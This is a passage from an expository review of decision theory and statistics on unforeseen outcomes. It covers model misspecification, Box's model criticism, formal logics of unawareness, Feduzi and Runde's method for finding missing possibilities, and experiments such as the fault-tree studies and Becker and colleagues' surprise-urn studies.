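He could have divided C differently, so the rule does not determine his final credences. But A must remain twice as probable as B, because the evidence contradicts no part of either. A's final probability must also be between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on how much of C he gave to the second variant. An observer can check these limits without knowing how he divided C.

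The rule is much less informative when the evidence could be either true or false under every possibility on the old list. Suppose the patient learns that some samples go to a specialist laboratory he had never heard of, and that his is there. If he thinks doctors send the laboratory samples from 10% of A and B cases but 80% of C cases, his credence in C rises from 25% to 73%. With other guesses, he could have reached almost any credences in the three diseases. The only restriction is that a disease with probability zero must stay at zero. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift and considers it reasonable that Bayesian principles hardly constrain the response.

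The rule applies only if the evidence is consistent with at least one possibility on the old list. Drawing a yellow ball rules out the whole list, unless the person at the urn had given some credence to a catch-all possibility.

### Whose reserve it is

The governor and the investor recover because they already have a better model to switch to, which is a serious problem if the aim is to explain unlisted outcomes. Ortoleva describes his agent as if she had a set of "conceivable" models in mind and used only one. Someone with such a set has already thought of the outcome and either ruled it out or ignored it. Piermont also distinguishes ruling out an outcome from never having thought of it. A roulette player who has ruled out 00 is certain of "not 00", but a patient who has never heard of the second variant of C has no credence in either its presence or its absence.

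Halpern and colleagues reply that the reserve belongs to the analyst. On their reading, beliefs conditional on an event of probability zero describe how the agent will behave after that event, and the agent need not hold or anticipate them. The governor may therefore be unaware that anyone might breed snakes, even though the system already contains the model he will adopt.

The reply is fair if the aim is to describe the governor's behavior from outside, but it does not help the governor, who cannot consult a reserve that only the analyst knows about. Somebody still has to work out that people are breeding snakes, and the theory does not explain how. The analyst can also leave out the true model, in which case the convergence theorem does not hold.

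An analyst's reserve also predicts little unless the analyst fixes it in advance. The two conditions on a conditional probability system allow almost any reaction to the first inexplicable event, so an analyst who chose the system afterward could fit whatever the governor did. Ortoleva's ban on circular beliefs rules out more, but an analyst can apply it only by comparing the agent's reactions to several pieces of information.

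### Growing confidence in a wrong model

An agent without a reserve first has to realize that her model is wrong, and she may never learn this by conditioning. Suppose the urn is 60% red and 40% black, but she considers only two models, one with two-thirds red and one with one-third. Each red ball doubles the odds on the redder model and each black ball halves them, so after 60 reds and 40 blacks the odds are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. After 600 reds and 400 blacks they are 2²⁰⁰ to one, and she is virtually certain of the two-thirds model, even though it is false.

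Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the general theory. Under fairly broad assumptions, conditioning concentrates belief on the listed model with the lowest average surprisal. For this urn, the average is 0.985 bits per draw for the redder model and 1.185 for the other. The gap of 0.2 bits adds up to 20 bits over 100 draws, which accounts for the factor of 2²⁰. More data usually reduce the effect of poorly chosen starting credences, but they generally do not correct a list that omits the truth.

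A wrong model also makes the estimate's error bars unreliable. When the model is right, a Bayesian 95% interval from a large sample contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Otherwise, the interval still shrinks around the nearest listed value as data accumulate, but its width may not match how much the estimate varies between experiments.

The nearest model may still be far from the truth in the respects that matter. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that it may not even give the best predictions. If two models are equally near the truth, belief can swing between them forever. With an urn that is exactly half red, the two models above are equally bad, yet in more than a third of samples of 100, the odds reach at least 1,000 to one for one of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*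 (2014) reports that, for a similar pair, the chance of strong conviction stays above 32% at every sample size.

Statisticians can slow this process by giving each observation less influence. If the agent raises every likelihood to the power of 1/2, a red ball multiplies the odds by √2 instead of 2. After 60 reds and 40 blacks, the odds are about 1,000 to one instead of a million to one, but the agent is still converging on the same wrong model.

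Other methods in Jewson's review replace surprisal with a measure of fit that limits the influence of any single outlier. This is sensible if somebody misread the color of a ball, but it could also let her carry on after a real yellow ball as if nothing important had happened. In 1982, the statistician George Box reported critics' concern that automatically downweighting odd observations may draw attention away from clues to new discoveries.

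### Checking a model without a rival

After a thousand draws, the person at the urn could have found her mistake by comparing her count of red balls with the number the redder model predicts. It predicts about 667, with a standard deviation of 15, but she has drawn 600, which is more than four standard deviations too few. She can tell that the model fits the draws badly without knowing what is in the urn.

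Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, treats such comparisons as a separate kind of inference, which he calls criticism, as opposed to estimation. He had developed the theory in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A Bayesian model gives a joint probability to the data and the unknown quantity, and this splits into two factors:

p(data and quantity) = p(quantity given data) × p(data)

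The analyst uses the first factor for estimation. It assumes that the model is right, so it can't be used to test that assumption. She uses the second factor to criticize the model. She can calculate it for every possible result before the experiment, then check whether the actual result is among the improbable ones.

In Box's example, an experimenter expects a success rate of about 20%, as confidently as if she had already seen 20 trials, and then runs ten trials. Box supposes that three succeed. The table adds the case in which eight succeed.

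| | 3 successes in 10 | 8 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate of the success rate | 23%, give or take 8 points | 40%, give or take 9 points |
| Chance, before the trials, of a result at least this improbable | 49% | 0.13% |

The two estimates look equally reasonable, and only the second row shows that eight successes hardly fit the model. Bailey and Box (1980) therefore hold in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that an analyst should rely on the estimate only after such checks have failed to discredit the model.

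The check avoids the difficulty with Ortoleva's threshold because it compares the result with the other results that could have occurred. Any particular order of ten balls is improbable, but so is every other order. Howard (2009) bases a measure of surprise on the same comparison in *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, for use when nobody has another model.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to fit the model first, use it to simulate data sets, and check whether the real data resemble them. This test is more lenient because the model has already adapted to the data. After eight successes in ten trials, the fitted model would produce eight or more about 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.13% before fitting. Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are too weak and how to strengthen them.

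Many Bayesians object that it makes no sense to reject a model except in favor of another. They say an analyst who takes other models seriously should add them to her list and condition on the evidence. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be right. Physicists around 1900 knew from anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect that Newtonian physics had problems, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

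Gelman had a similar experience on a smaller scale when he and Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. Their first model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, they saw that earlier bias predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. A new model showed that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, not to help one party. They had not specified an alternative before plotting the data, but they could see from the graph how the old model failed.

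A check can reveal only the kind of misfit it tests for. Suppose the ten draws from the urn had been six reds followed by four blacks. These counts fit a 60% red urn perfectly. But only two of the 210 possible orders of six reds and four blacks change color just once, so the order suggests that somebody may have switched urns after the sixth draw. An agent who only counted colors would miss this, however many data sets she simulated.

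## Expecting a surprise without knowing what it will be

Checking a model against evidence can reveal that something is missing. An agent may also suspect beforehand that her list of possibilities is incomplete, without knowing what it lacks. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson find it puzzling because nobody can predict which new possibility will occur to her without having already thought of it. Yet people learn that new possibilities tend to turn up in certain situations, especially novel or complex ones.

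Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker can reasonably expect side effects that nobody has yet described. People can expect pleasant surprises in the same way, as when they go to arts festivals partly to discover artists and genres they have never heard of.

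### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

The usual models of knowledge cannot represent an agent who has failed to think of something, let alone one who suspects she has. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved this for models with a single set of states in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. In these models, an event is a set of states, and the agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible.

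Earlier economists had hoped to represent unawareness as double ignorance, which means not knowing something and not knowing that you don't know it. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. If a man breaks into a house, the dog barks. If a dog gets in, the cat howls. If nobody breaks in, the house is silent. Watson understands a bark or a howl, but he learns nothing from silence and still considers all three states possible. On a silent night he does not know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because one of the states he considers possible is the one in which the dog barks and he does know. He therefore seems to be unaware of human intruders.

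He has this double ignorance only on silent nights, however, so in the model "Watson is unaware of human intruders" is the same event as "nobody broke in". Watson never knows that nobody broke in, but he always knows that he doesn't know it. By the same test, he is therefore aware of that event, even though he is supposed to be unaware of it.

Dekel and colleagues showed that no standard model can avoid such problems. Applied to someone who has never thought of yellow balls, their conditions are:

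1. If she is unaware of yellow, she does not know that the ball is yellow, and she does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of yellow in particular.
3. If she is unaware of yellow, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. She knows any event that holds in every state.

Suppose that in some state she is unaware of yellow, and let F stand for "she is unaware of yellow". By condition 3, she is unaware of F, so by condition 1 she does not know that she does not know F. But by condition 2 she never knows F, so "she does not know F" is true in every state, and by condition 4 she knows it. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which she is unaware of yellow, or of anything else.

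Weakening condition 4 hardly helps. Suppose it requires only that an agent who is aware of an event knows that the event either happens or doesn't. Dekel and colleagues prove that an agent who is unaware of even one event must then be unaware of every event and know nothing.

They trace the problem to two features of standard models. First, whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. "She does not know F" and "the ball is red or it isn't" are both true in every state, so they are the same event in the model, although only the second is obvious to her. Second, the same states describe both how the world might be and how she thinks it might be. If yellow has never occurred to her, a statement about yellow should be neither true nor false in the states she has in mind.

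### Objections to the theorem

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues for giving up condition 4, because an agent who is unaware of something does not know every event that holds in all states. This is a natural response, but it has a drawback if the other three conditions stay. By Dekel and colleagues' second result, some agent must then be aware of an event but not know that it either happens or doesn't.

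In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) object that the theorem imposes its conditions on every state, including states that are in a model only to represent what the agent considers possible and are not meant to describe her accurately. They construct a standard three-state model in which the conditions hold in the state that represents the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state.

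They then prove a different impossibility result, whose conditions need to hold only in that one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of both. In a standard model, "red" is the same event as "red and the event that always holds", so an agent who is aware of red is also aware of the event that always holds. That event is the negation of the impossible event, so she is aware of the impossible event too. But the impossible event is the same as "the impossible event and yellow", so she is aware of yellow.

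Fritz and Lederman distinguish three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that for two of these, someone can be aware of "A and B" without being aware of A, so standard models may still work for those two. It is hard to see how this could happen with concepts, though, since nobody could have the concepts for "the ball is yellow and heavy" without having those for "the ball is yellow". A standard state space still looks inadequate for outcomes that are unlisted in the strict sense.

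### Richer and poorer state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, ordered by how much each can describe. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) illustrates the idea with a company worth $100 a share. A lawsuit might lower this value by $20, and an innovation might raise it by the same amount. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and a potential buyer has thought only of the innovation.

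The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. A poorer space has two states that specify only whether there is a lawsuit, another has two that specify only whether there is an innovation, and the poorest has a single state that specifies neither. Each state in a richer space corresponds to a less detailed state in each poorer one. Whatever actually happens, the owner considers possible only the two states in the lawsuit-only space, where the statement "there is an innovation" is neither true nor false.

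This avoids the contradiction without giving up any of the four conditions. The owner never knows that he is unaware of the innovation, but this fact now holds only in states whose descriptions can include the innovation. It does not hold in the states he has in mind, so he need not know it.

The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so both may be happy to trade at $100. Economists had proved that, under standard assumptions, rational people would not trade merely because they had different information. Heifetz and colleagues show that rational people can trade if they are unaware of different things.

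The model represents the owner's unawareness but not any suspicion he might have that he is unaware of something. The states he considers possible make no reference to the innovation, and a statement that he is missing something would belong to a richer space than his own. He is as confident in his two states as he would be if they were complete.

### Saying that something is missing

A doctor in general practice may know that specialists have thought of treatments she has not, without being able to name one. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, devised a logic that can express this. It contains the statement "there is something of which I am unaware", and an agent can know that this is true without knowing it of any particular thing. In symbols, with X for what she knows and A for what she is aware of, it is

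X(∃x ¬A(x)).

In the first version, the doctor could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. Every possible world had the same basic statements, and she was aware of the same ones in every world she considered possible. "I am aware of everything" was therefore true in all those worlds or false in all of them, so she was certain that it was true or certain that it was false. Halpern and Rêgo solved this in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) by letting the basic statements differ between worlds. The doctor can then consider it possible that she has thought of everything and also possible that she has missed something.

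In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) add probabilities and represent the missing statements with placeholders, which they call shadow propositions. When the agent becomes aware of something new, she drops the worlds with too few placeholders for it and replaces a placeholder with the new statement in the others.

In one of their examples, a man sees someone behave oddly and has to judge whether she is irrational. Suppose he is 90% confident that he has thought of everything relevant. If he has, he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is irrational, but if he has missed something that might explain her behavior, he thinks the chance is only 20%. His overall credence that she is irrational is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. When he becomes aware of a consideration he had missed, he rules out the possibility that he had thought of everything, and his credence falls to 0.2, even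 before he learns whether the consideration applies to her.

Halpern and Piermont present such cases as a departure from reverse Bayesianism, since the odds that she is irrational fall from almost 3:1 to 1:4. But as in the surprise party example, the specific possibilities that remain keep their old ratio, here 0.02 to 0.08. The result also depends on the man having had some doubt beforehand. If he had been certain that he was aware of everything, the discovery would have had probability zero, and Halpern and Piermont do not constrain his new beliefs in that case.

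### Acting on a suspicion

Halpern and colleagues, whose model of the governor and the cobras gave an agent new beliefs only after a surprise, also extend it to an agent who expects to be surprised. She assigns each action a a probability ξ(a) that it will produce something none of her current models can explain. She also has a single number, v*, for how much she thinks such a discovery would be worth, including its effect on her later decisions. The value of an action is then

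ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × ordinary value,

where the ordinary value is what she expects if nothing inexplicable happens, again including later decisions.

Suppose an agent is considering an unfamiliar action that is worth 3 if nothing surprising happens and has a 0.1 chance of a surprise worth 5. Its total value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, so she prefers it to a safe action worth 3.1. If she thinks a surprise would be worth only 2, the total is 0.2 + 2.7 = 2.9, and she chooses the safe action. With the chance of surprise at 0.1, the two actions are equally good when a surprise is worth 4. If a surprise is worth 5, they are equally good when its chance is 0.05. Modest changes in either the chance or the value of a surprise can therefore reverse her choice.

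The agent also revises the chance of surprise as she observes what her actions do. She settles when her best action changes neither her beliefs about the world nor her estimate of that chance. The tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise had no reason to skip it when its members were certain of their model, but they could have one if they allow for surprise. They would still have to value discovery very highly to skip the ritual, because they are content with their lives and expect a day without it to be terrible.

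Using one v* for every action is a serious simplification, because an unexpected discovery at an arts festival is probably welcome, while an unexpected effect of particles in the stratosphere could be a disaster. Steele and Stefánsson instead add a column marked "??" to an ordinary decision table to cover the possibilities the agent suspects she is missing, and each action gets its own value in that column. Suppose a policymaker rates doing nothing at 0 whatever happens, and rates solar radiation management at 10 under every outcome she has listed. If she gives "??" a probability of 0.1 and rates the policy at −100 in that column, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. This is below 0, so she rejects the policy even though she prefers it to doing nothing under every outcome she has listed.

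### Where the numbers could come from

Halpern and colleagues do not explain how an agent should choose v* or ξ. In repeatable cases, she can base a first estimate of ξ on past rates of surprise, as in the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a new species. For a technology that nobody has tried, she has to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to count. She could get a different rate for solar radiation management depending on whether she compares it to volcanic eruptions, large engineering projects or introduced pest controls.

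Putting a value on discovery is harder. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences they have never had, except by how much they value discovery. Karni and Vierø likewise interpret the value of an unknown outcome as how much the agent generally likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think the agent can do better, because she usually knows something about the kind of surprise to expect. A policymaker might rate the unknown effects of a major new technology as bad because earlier technologies have disrupted natural and social systems in ways nobody foresaw.

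However, the average value of past surprises can depend heavily on a single one. Suppose an agent remembers ten discoveries, nine worth 6 each and one worth −40. Their average is 1.4, which makes the unfamiliar action above worth 2.84, less than the safe one. If she forgets the disaster, the average rises to 6 and the action is worth 3.3. A rare disaster affects the average value far more than it affects the rate of surprise, and a short record may not include one.

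An observer can sometimes infer an agent's probabilities and values from her choices. Piermont showed that someone who pays to postpone a decision, even though every plan she can think of is already available, reveals that she expects to think of something new. In the example above, if she puts the chance of surprise at 0.1 and still chooses the safe action, she values discovery at no more than 4. But the observer can't tell from these choices whether her probabilities and values are reasonable.

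### Searching for what is missing

An agent who suspects her list is incomplete can also try to complete it. Feduzi and Runde propose a method based on Francis Bacon's 1620 work. Bacon held that a hypothesis gains support from surviving varied attempts to eliminate it, not from the number of cases that agree with it.

Karl von Frisch's research on bees shows how trying to rule out known explanations can reveal a factor the researcher had not considered. Bees kept returning to sugar water on a blue card, and he suspected that they could see blue. To test other explanations, he surrounded the card with gray cards of every shade in case the bees were recognizing a shade of gray, rearranged the cards in case they remembered the blue card's location, and covered the blue card with glass in case they smelled it. The bees still went to it. In related tests involving shapes, he got contradictory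 results until he took into account whether a shape was broken or unbroken, a variable he discovered during the work.

Managers can rarely run such experiments, so Feduzi and Runde adapt the method to predictions:

1. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, and identify the one with the most evidence behind it.
2. Imagine an influence that the evidence neither supports nor excludes, and that would lead to a much worse outcome than that one.
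3. Look for evidence strong enough to make this new outcome at least as well supported as the current favorite.
4. Revise the list in light of whatever turns up, and repeat.
5. Switch to imagining much better outcomes when the favorite changes, or when ideas run out and every worse outcome already listed has had its own test. Keep alternating until neither direction produces anything new.

In their invented example, Kate works for an Italian coffee retailer that may open shops in the Middle East. At first she sees three possible outcomes, unfavorable, moderate and favorable, and considers the moderate one most likely.

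| What Kate imagines | What she finds | What happens to her list |
|---|---|---|
| A shock to the coffee supply | Research warning that global warming could wipe out indigenous Arabica coffee | She replaces all three outcomes with gloomier ones |
| Sanctions that stop all trade | Nothing to suggest that sanctions are imminent | She rejects this outcome |
| Resistance to Italian goods | A boycott that badly hurt a Danish dairy company after a Danish newspaper published caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad, which an Italian paper reprinted | She adds a catastrophic outcome |

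She then runs out of ideas, finds no further evidence for the other outcomes on her list, and stops with four. Searching for sanctions was useful even though she found none, because it made her think of boycotts. Suggesting new outcomes is the method's main advantage over checking whether existing predictions still hold, which may only eliminate outcomes. But this example is invented, so it isn't evidence that managers who use the method miss less than those who don't.

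Kate rejects the possibility of sanctions because she finds no sign that they are coming, which is weak evidence about a project that will last for years. Feduzi and Runde acknowledge that the method may discard a hypothesis that later proves true. Kate is still better off than if she had never considered sanctions, because she would know which judgment to revisit if they were imposed.

The method also directs her toward extreme outcomes. This counteracts people's tendency to imagine futures that are too similar, but it may make her overlook an unfamiliar cause with only moderate effects. Like the voltmeter's wiring, such a cause could matter for other decisions even if it hardly changed this one.

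She has no good rule for when to stop searching. Economists usually advise continuing until the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort, but she cannot calculate the benefit of finding something she has not imagined. Her list may still be incomplete when she runs out of ideas. Feduzi and Runde claim only that the method helps people make better use of the imagination they have.

Feduzi and Runde distinguish unknowns that someone could have uncovered with enough information and thought from those that nobody could have foreseen at the time, because nothing yet existed that pointed to them. They therefore recommend using the method both to draw up the list of possibilities and to keep monitoring it as new information arrives.

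## Experiments on incomplete lists and unforeseen events

People search for missing outcomes only if they suspect that some are missing. Three psychologists removed large parts of a list and tested how well people could estimate how much was missing. More recently, economists have added surprise outcomes to urns and lotteries to see how people revise their beliefs.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of failure. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) used one that showed why a car might not start. Its six main branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh was labeled "all other problems".

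The same psychologists describe the task in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students considered 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three main branches missing. The psychologists told every group in the instructions that the main branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

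Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree omitted those three branches should have assigned both shares, 46.8% in total, to "all other problems", but they assigned it only 14%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other" in the full tree | "All other" in the shortened tree | What it should have been | Share of the missing probability that moved |
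|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches that were still visible. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving causes out of a risk analysis could therefore make the whole system look safer.

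The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems too harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the probability and the students 16%. However, only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The causes left off the tree were all known possibilities. Most drivers have heard of a dead battery, but students who did not see it on the tree still allowed too little probability for it. The experiment cannot measure how much probability people allow for causes nobody has thought of, because there is no full tree to compare their answers with.

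### Why the catch-all gets too little

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the tree do not come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people think of a missing cause but count it under one of the remaining branches, such as attributing an ignition fault to the battery.
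- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Under the third explanation, the students' answers might have been reasonable. The instructions called the visible branches "major deficiencies", so a student could infer that anything else was minor. This inference would be a weak justification for a mechanic's answers, because mechanics had years of experience.

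To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. They also had people think of causes, which tested availability, and sort causes into branches, which tested ambiguity. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity sometimes makes the problem worse.

In the 1978 experiments, people also judged a branch to be more important when it appeared as two separate parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this effect central to their support theory in 1994. They found that when people judge the parts of a category separately, their estimates often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Psychologists call this unpacking. For example, someone might put the chance of an electrical fault at 30%, but give 20% each to a battery fault and any other electrical fault.

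People who follow Kaplan and Garrick's advice to include a catch-all "other" category in a risk analysis are likely to give it too little probability if they rely on intuition, because nobody has unpacked it into specific causes. They can reduce the problem by listing more causes, but they can list only the ones they think of.

### Surprising people without lying to them

In another paper called *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2021) tested how people revise their beliefs after a surprise. They ran two preregistered experiments, mainly to find out whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities when they add a new outcome.

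Becker and colleagues first had to work out how to produce an unforeseen event. Ideally, it would come without warning and immediately affect participants' pay, so that they had a reason to take it seriously. But an experimenter who leads people to expect one gamble and then pays them according to another could be accused of deception. The researchers therefore ran two versions, each with only one of these two features.

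In both versions, a randomly chosen participant drew a ball 20 times from an urn with 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190, returning it each time, while the others watched. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth 5 euro cents each, and the experimenters did not reveal how many balls of each kind there were. The observers then estimated the probability of each prize and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a draw. The payment rules rewarded honest answers.

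The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which they had kept hidden. It held 15 balls, all marked 15 in some sessions and all marked 375 in others. After participants had seen one of these balls, the experimenters emptied the second urn into the first and asked for new estimates.

The experimenters told people in the unannounced version that the first urn contained "two and only two prizes", which was true at the time, but not that its contents might change. To avoid cheating them, the experimenters made the draw that would settle their first selling price before adding new balls. People in the forewarned version knew from the start that new balls might go into the urn, and the draw for their first price took place after the balls were added.

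Becker and colleagues call the unannounced event "reasonably unforeseeable" because they doubt that a laboratory can produce anything objectively unforeseeable. They also count an event as unforeseen if a person had thought of it and given it probability zero. Their definition therefore covers both outcomes a person has ruled out and outcomes missing from the person's list, and the experiment does not separate the two. Anyone told that an urn contains only two prizes can rule out a third. The hidden second urn is more likely to be something participants had never thought of.

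### Whether people keep the old ratios

The experiment had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. On average, they lowered both their old estimates after the surprise but hardly changed the ratio between them.

| Version and new prize | Participants | Fall in estimate for 80 | Fall in estimate for 190 | 95% interval for the change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, 15 | 76 | 10.1 points | 13.0 points | −0.06 to 0.05 |
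| Unannounced, 375 | 75 | 10.2 points | 12.5 points | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Forewarned, 15 | 93 | 10.0 points | 13.6 points | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Forewarned, 375 | 100 | 7.5 points | 10.8 points | −0.04 to 0.05 |

The true ratio of 80s to 190s was 24/36, or 0.67, both before and after. The average change in people's ratios was below 0.04 in every group. A Bayesian test favored no average change over some change, by factors of about 7 to 16.

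Although the average change was near zero, only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios could be compared followed the rule exactly by keeping the same ratio. The others mostly made small changes, and in three of the four groups the changes went about equally often in each direction. In the fourth, where the forewarned participants saw a prize of 375, the changes were also small, but 61 people moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, a statistically reliable difference. Participants' scores on a reasoning test did not predict how closely they kept to the rule.

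In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each explored four virtual urns. (Becker and colleagues had planned for 300 but could not reach that number because of the COVID-19 pandemic.) Every urn held 100 marbles in two to four colors, and participants did not know which colors or how many. They drew 30 marbles from each urn, putting the marble back each time. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each color they had seen, and how many were of any other color.

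Becker and colleagues compared the ratios just before and just after a third or fourth color appeared. After correction for multiple tests, none of the nine comparisons showed a reliable change. The evidence for no change is weaker than in the first experiment, because two of the comparisons favored it only slightly. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where a ratio stayed exactly the same, the person had not changed any of their old estimates. The program had a button for re-entering the previous estimate, which may have encouraged this. But someone who has already set marbles aside for "any other color" can also sensibly leave the old estimates alone.

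### Whether people expected something new

The first experiment did not ask about unseen prizes, but participants could leave room for them by giving estimates that added up to less than 100%. Before the surprise, only ten of the 344 participants did so, including six of the 193 who had heard that new balls might arrive. Becker and colleagues conclude that people generally do not expect the unknown when it is reasonably unforeseeable.

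This conclusion needs some qualification. Participants in the unannounced version had heard that there were only two prizes, so they may have believed the experimenters. Those in the forewarned version were estimating the urn's current contents, so they could have expected new balls later and still thought that it held only 80s and 190s.

Although the forewarned participants' probabilities left no room for a new prize, their selling prices suggest that the warning affected them. Before the surprise, they asked for 135 to 138 tokens on average, compared with about 110 in the unannounced version. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope about the unknown. They also point out that people tend to set higher selling prices for more uncertain gambles, perhaps because they think about what they would be giving up.

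After the surprise, 44 people allowed for the possibility of yet another prize. The increase was statistically significant only among people who had been forewarned and had just seen the low prize.

In the second experiment, people were asked directly about unseen colors. They initially thought many marbles were of other colors, but their estimate fell by about 0.75 marbles with each draw and by a further 8.4 with each new color they saw. After 30 draws, about a third still expected another color, which was not unreasonable because a color with a single marble would have had a 74% chance of not appearing by then.

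The fall after each new color is odder, since a new color is not a reason to expect fewer others under either Zabell's version of De Morgan's rule or the two-parameter rule. Participants seem to have assumed that the urn held a limited number of colors, so each new one left fewer to find. But the effect was not statistically reliable in the second half of the draws, when few new colors appeared. Participants who started with a four-color urn also expected no more surprises from later urns than those who started with a two-color urn.

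Becker and colleagues think participants were also prone to unpacking. Just before the fourth color appeared in the last urn, participants assigned an average of 13 marbles to unseen colors. Afterward they assigned about 11.5 to the new color and 11.7 to colors still unseen, 23.2 in all, so hardly any of the new color's share came from the marbles previously assigned to unseen colors.

Some increase is reasonable, because a new color is evidence that the person had underestimated the unseen colors. Becker and colleagues argue that this learning should matter less as draws accumulate, but the combined estimate rose by a larger factor for later colors. It was 1.2 to 1.5 times the previous catch-all when the second color appeared and 2.2 to 2.3 times when the fourth did.

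De Morgan's rule shows why this argument is weak. If an agent starts with no known colors, the catch-all (the chance of a new color) is 1/11 after ten draws. If the next marble is a new color, that color and the catch-all each get 1/12, so their total is 1.83 times the old catch-all. If the new color had come on the second draw, the factor would have been 1.33. This factor approaches 2 as draws accumulate, even though the agent is consistent. A rising factor therefore does not prove that participants were unpacking, though they may have been.

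### Asking without suggesting

Asking people about a catch-all encourages them to add one to their list, which makes it hard to measure what they had already thought of. In one experiment, nobody mentioned unseen prizes and almost none of the participants allowed for them, while in the other, the screen had a box for "any other color" and people filled it in. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

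Asking someone about a particular outcome, such as whether an urn might contain yellow balls, is a problem because the question makes her think of it. She may also overestimate its probability, since Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more dangerous. Their example is the early debate about recombinant DNA, in which scientists raised hypothetical risks and soon regretted the alarm that followed.

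A person's estimate for the catch-all also does not show which possibilities are on her list. As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, a participant who allows for other colors may be thinking only of red and blue, so a purple marble could still surprise her.

Stating the probabilities of the known outcomes can reveal that the list is incomplete. If an experimenter describes three outcomes of a lottery whose probabilities add up to 68%, participants can tell that at least one outcome is missing. Ma and Schipper (2017) avoided this in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?* by giving only relative likelihoods, such as "this outcome is twelve times as likely as that one".

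In one of their treatments, 82 participants saw a lottery with prizes of $14, $20 and $25, but it also had hidden prizes of $0 and $8. If a hidden prize came up, participants saw a red message announcing a surprise and giving the new amount. The average value was $17.32 for the three visible prizes and $13 for all five. The experimenters had not said that the list was complete, but participants had little reason to doubt that it was, so the design comes close to the kind of deception that Becker and colleagues tried to avoid.

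Ma and Schipper tested whether such surprises change people's willingness to take risks. Theories of growing awareness usually assume that they do not. The 437 participants chose between a fully described lottery and various sure amounts, before and after the part with hidden prizes. The surprises had no detectable effect on these choices. In an earlier experiment with more than 500 participants, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov had found that people became more cautious after dealing with incompletely described lotteries.

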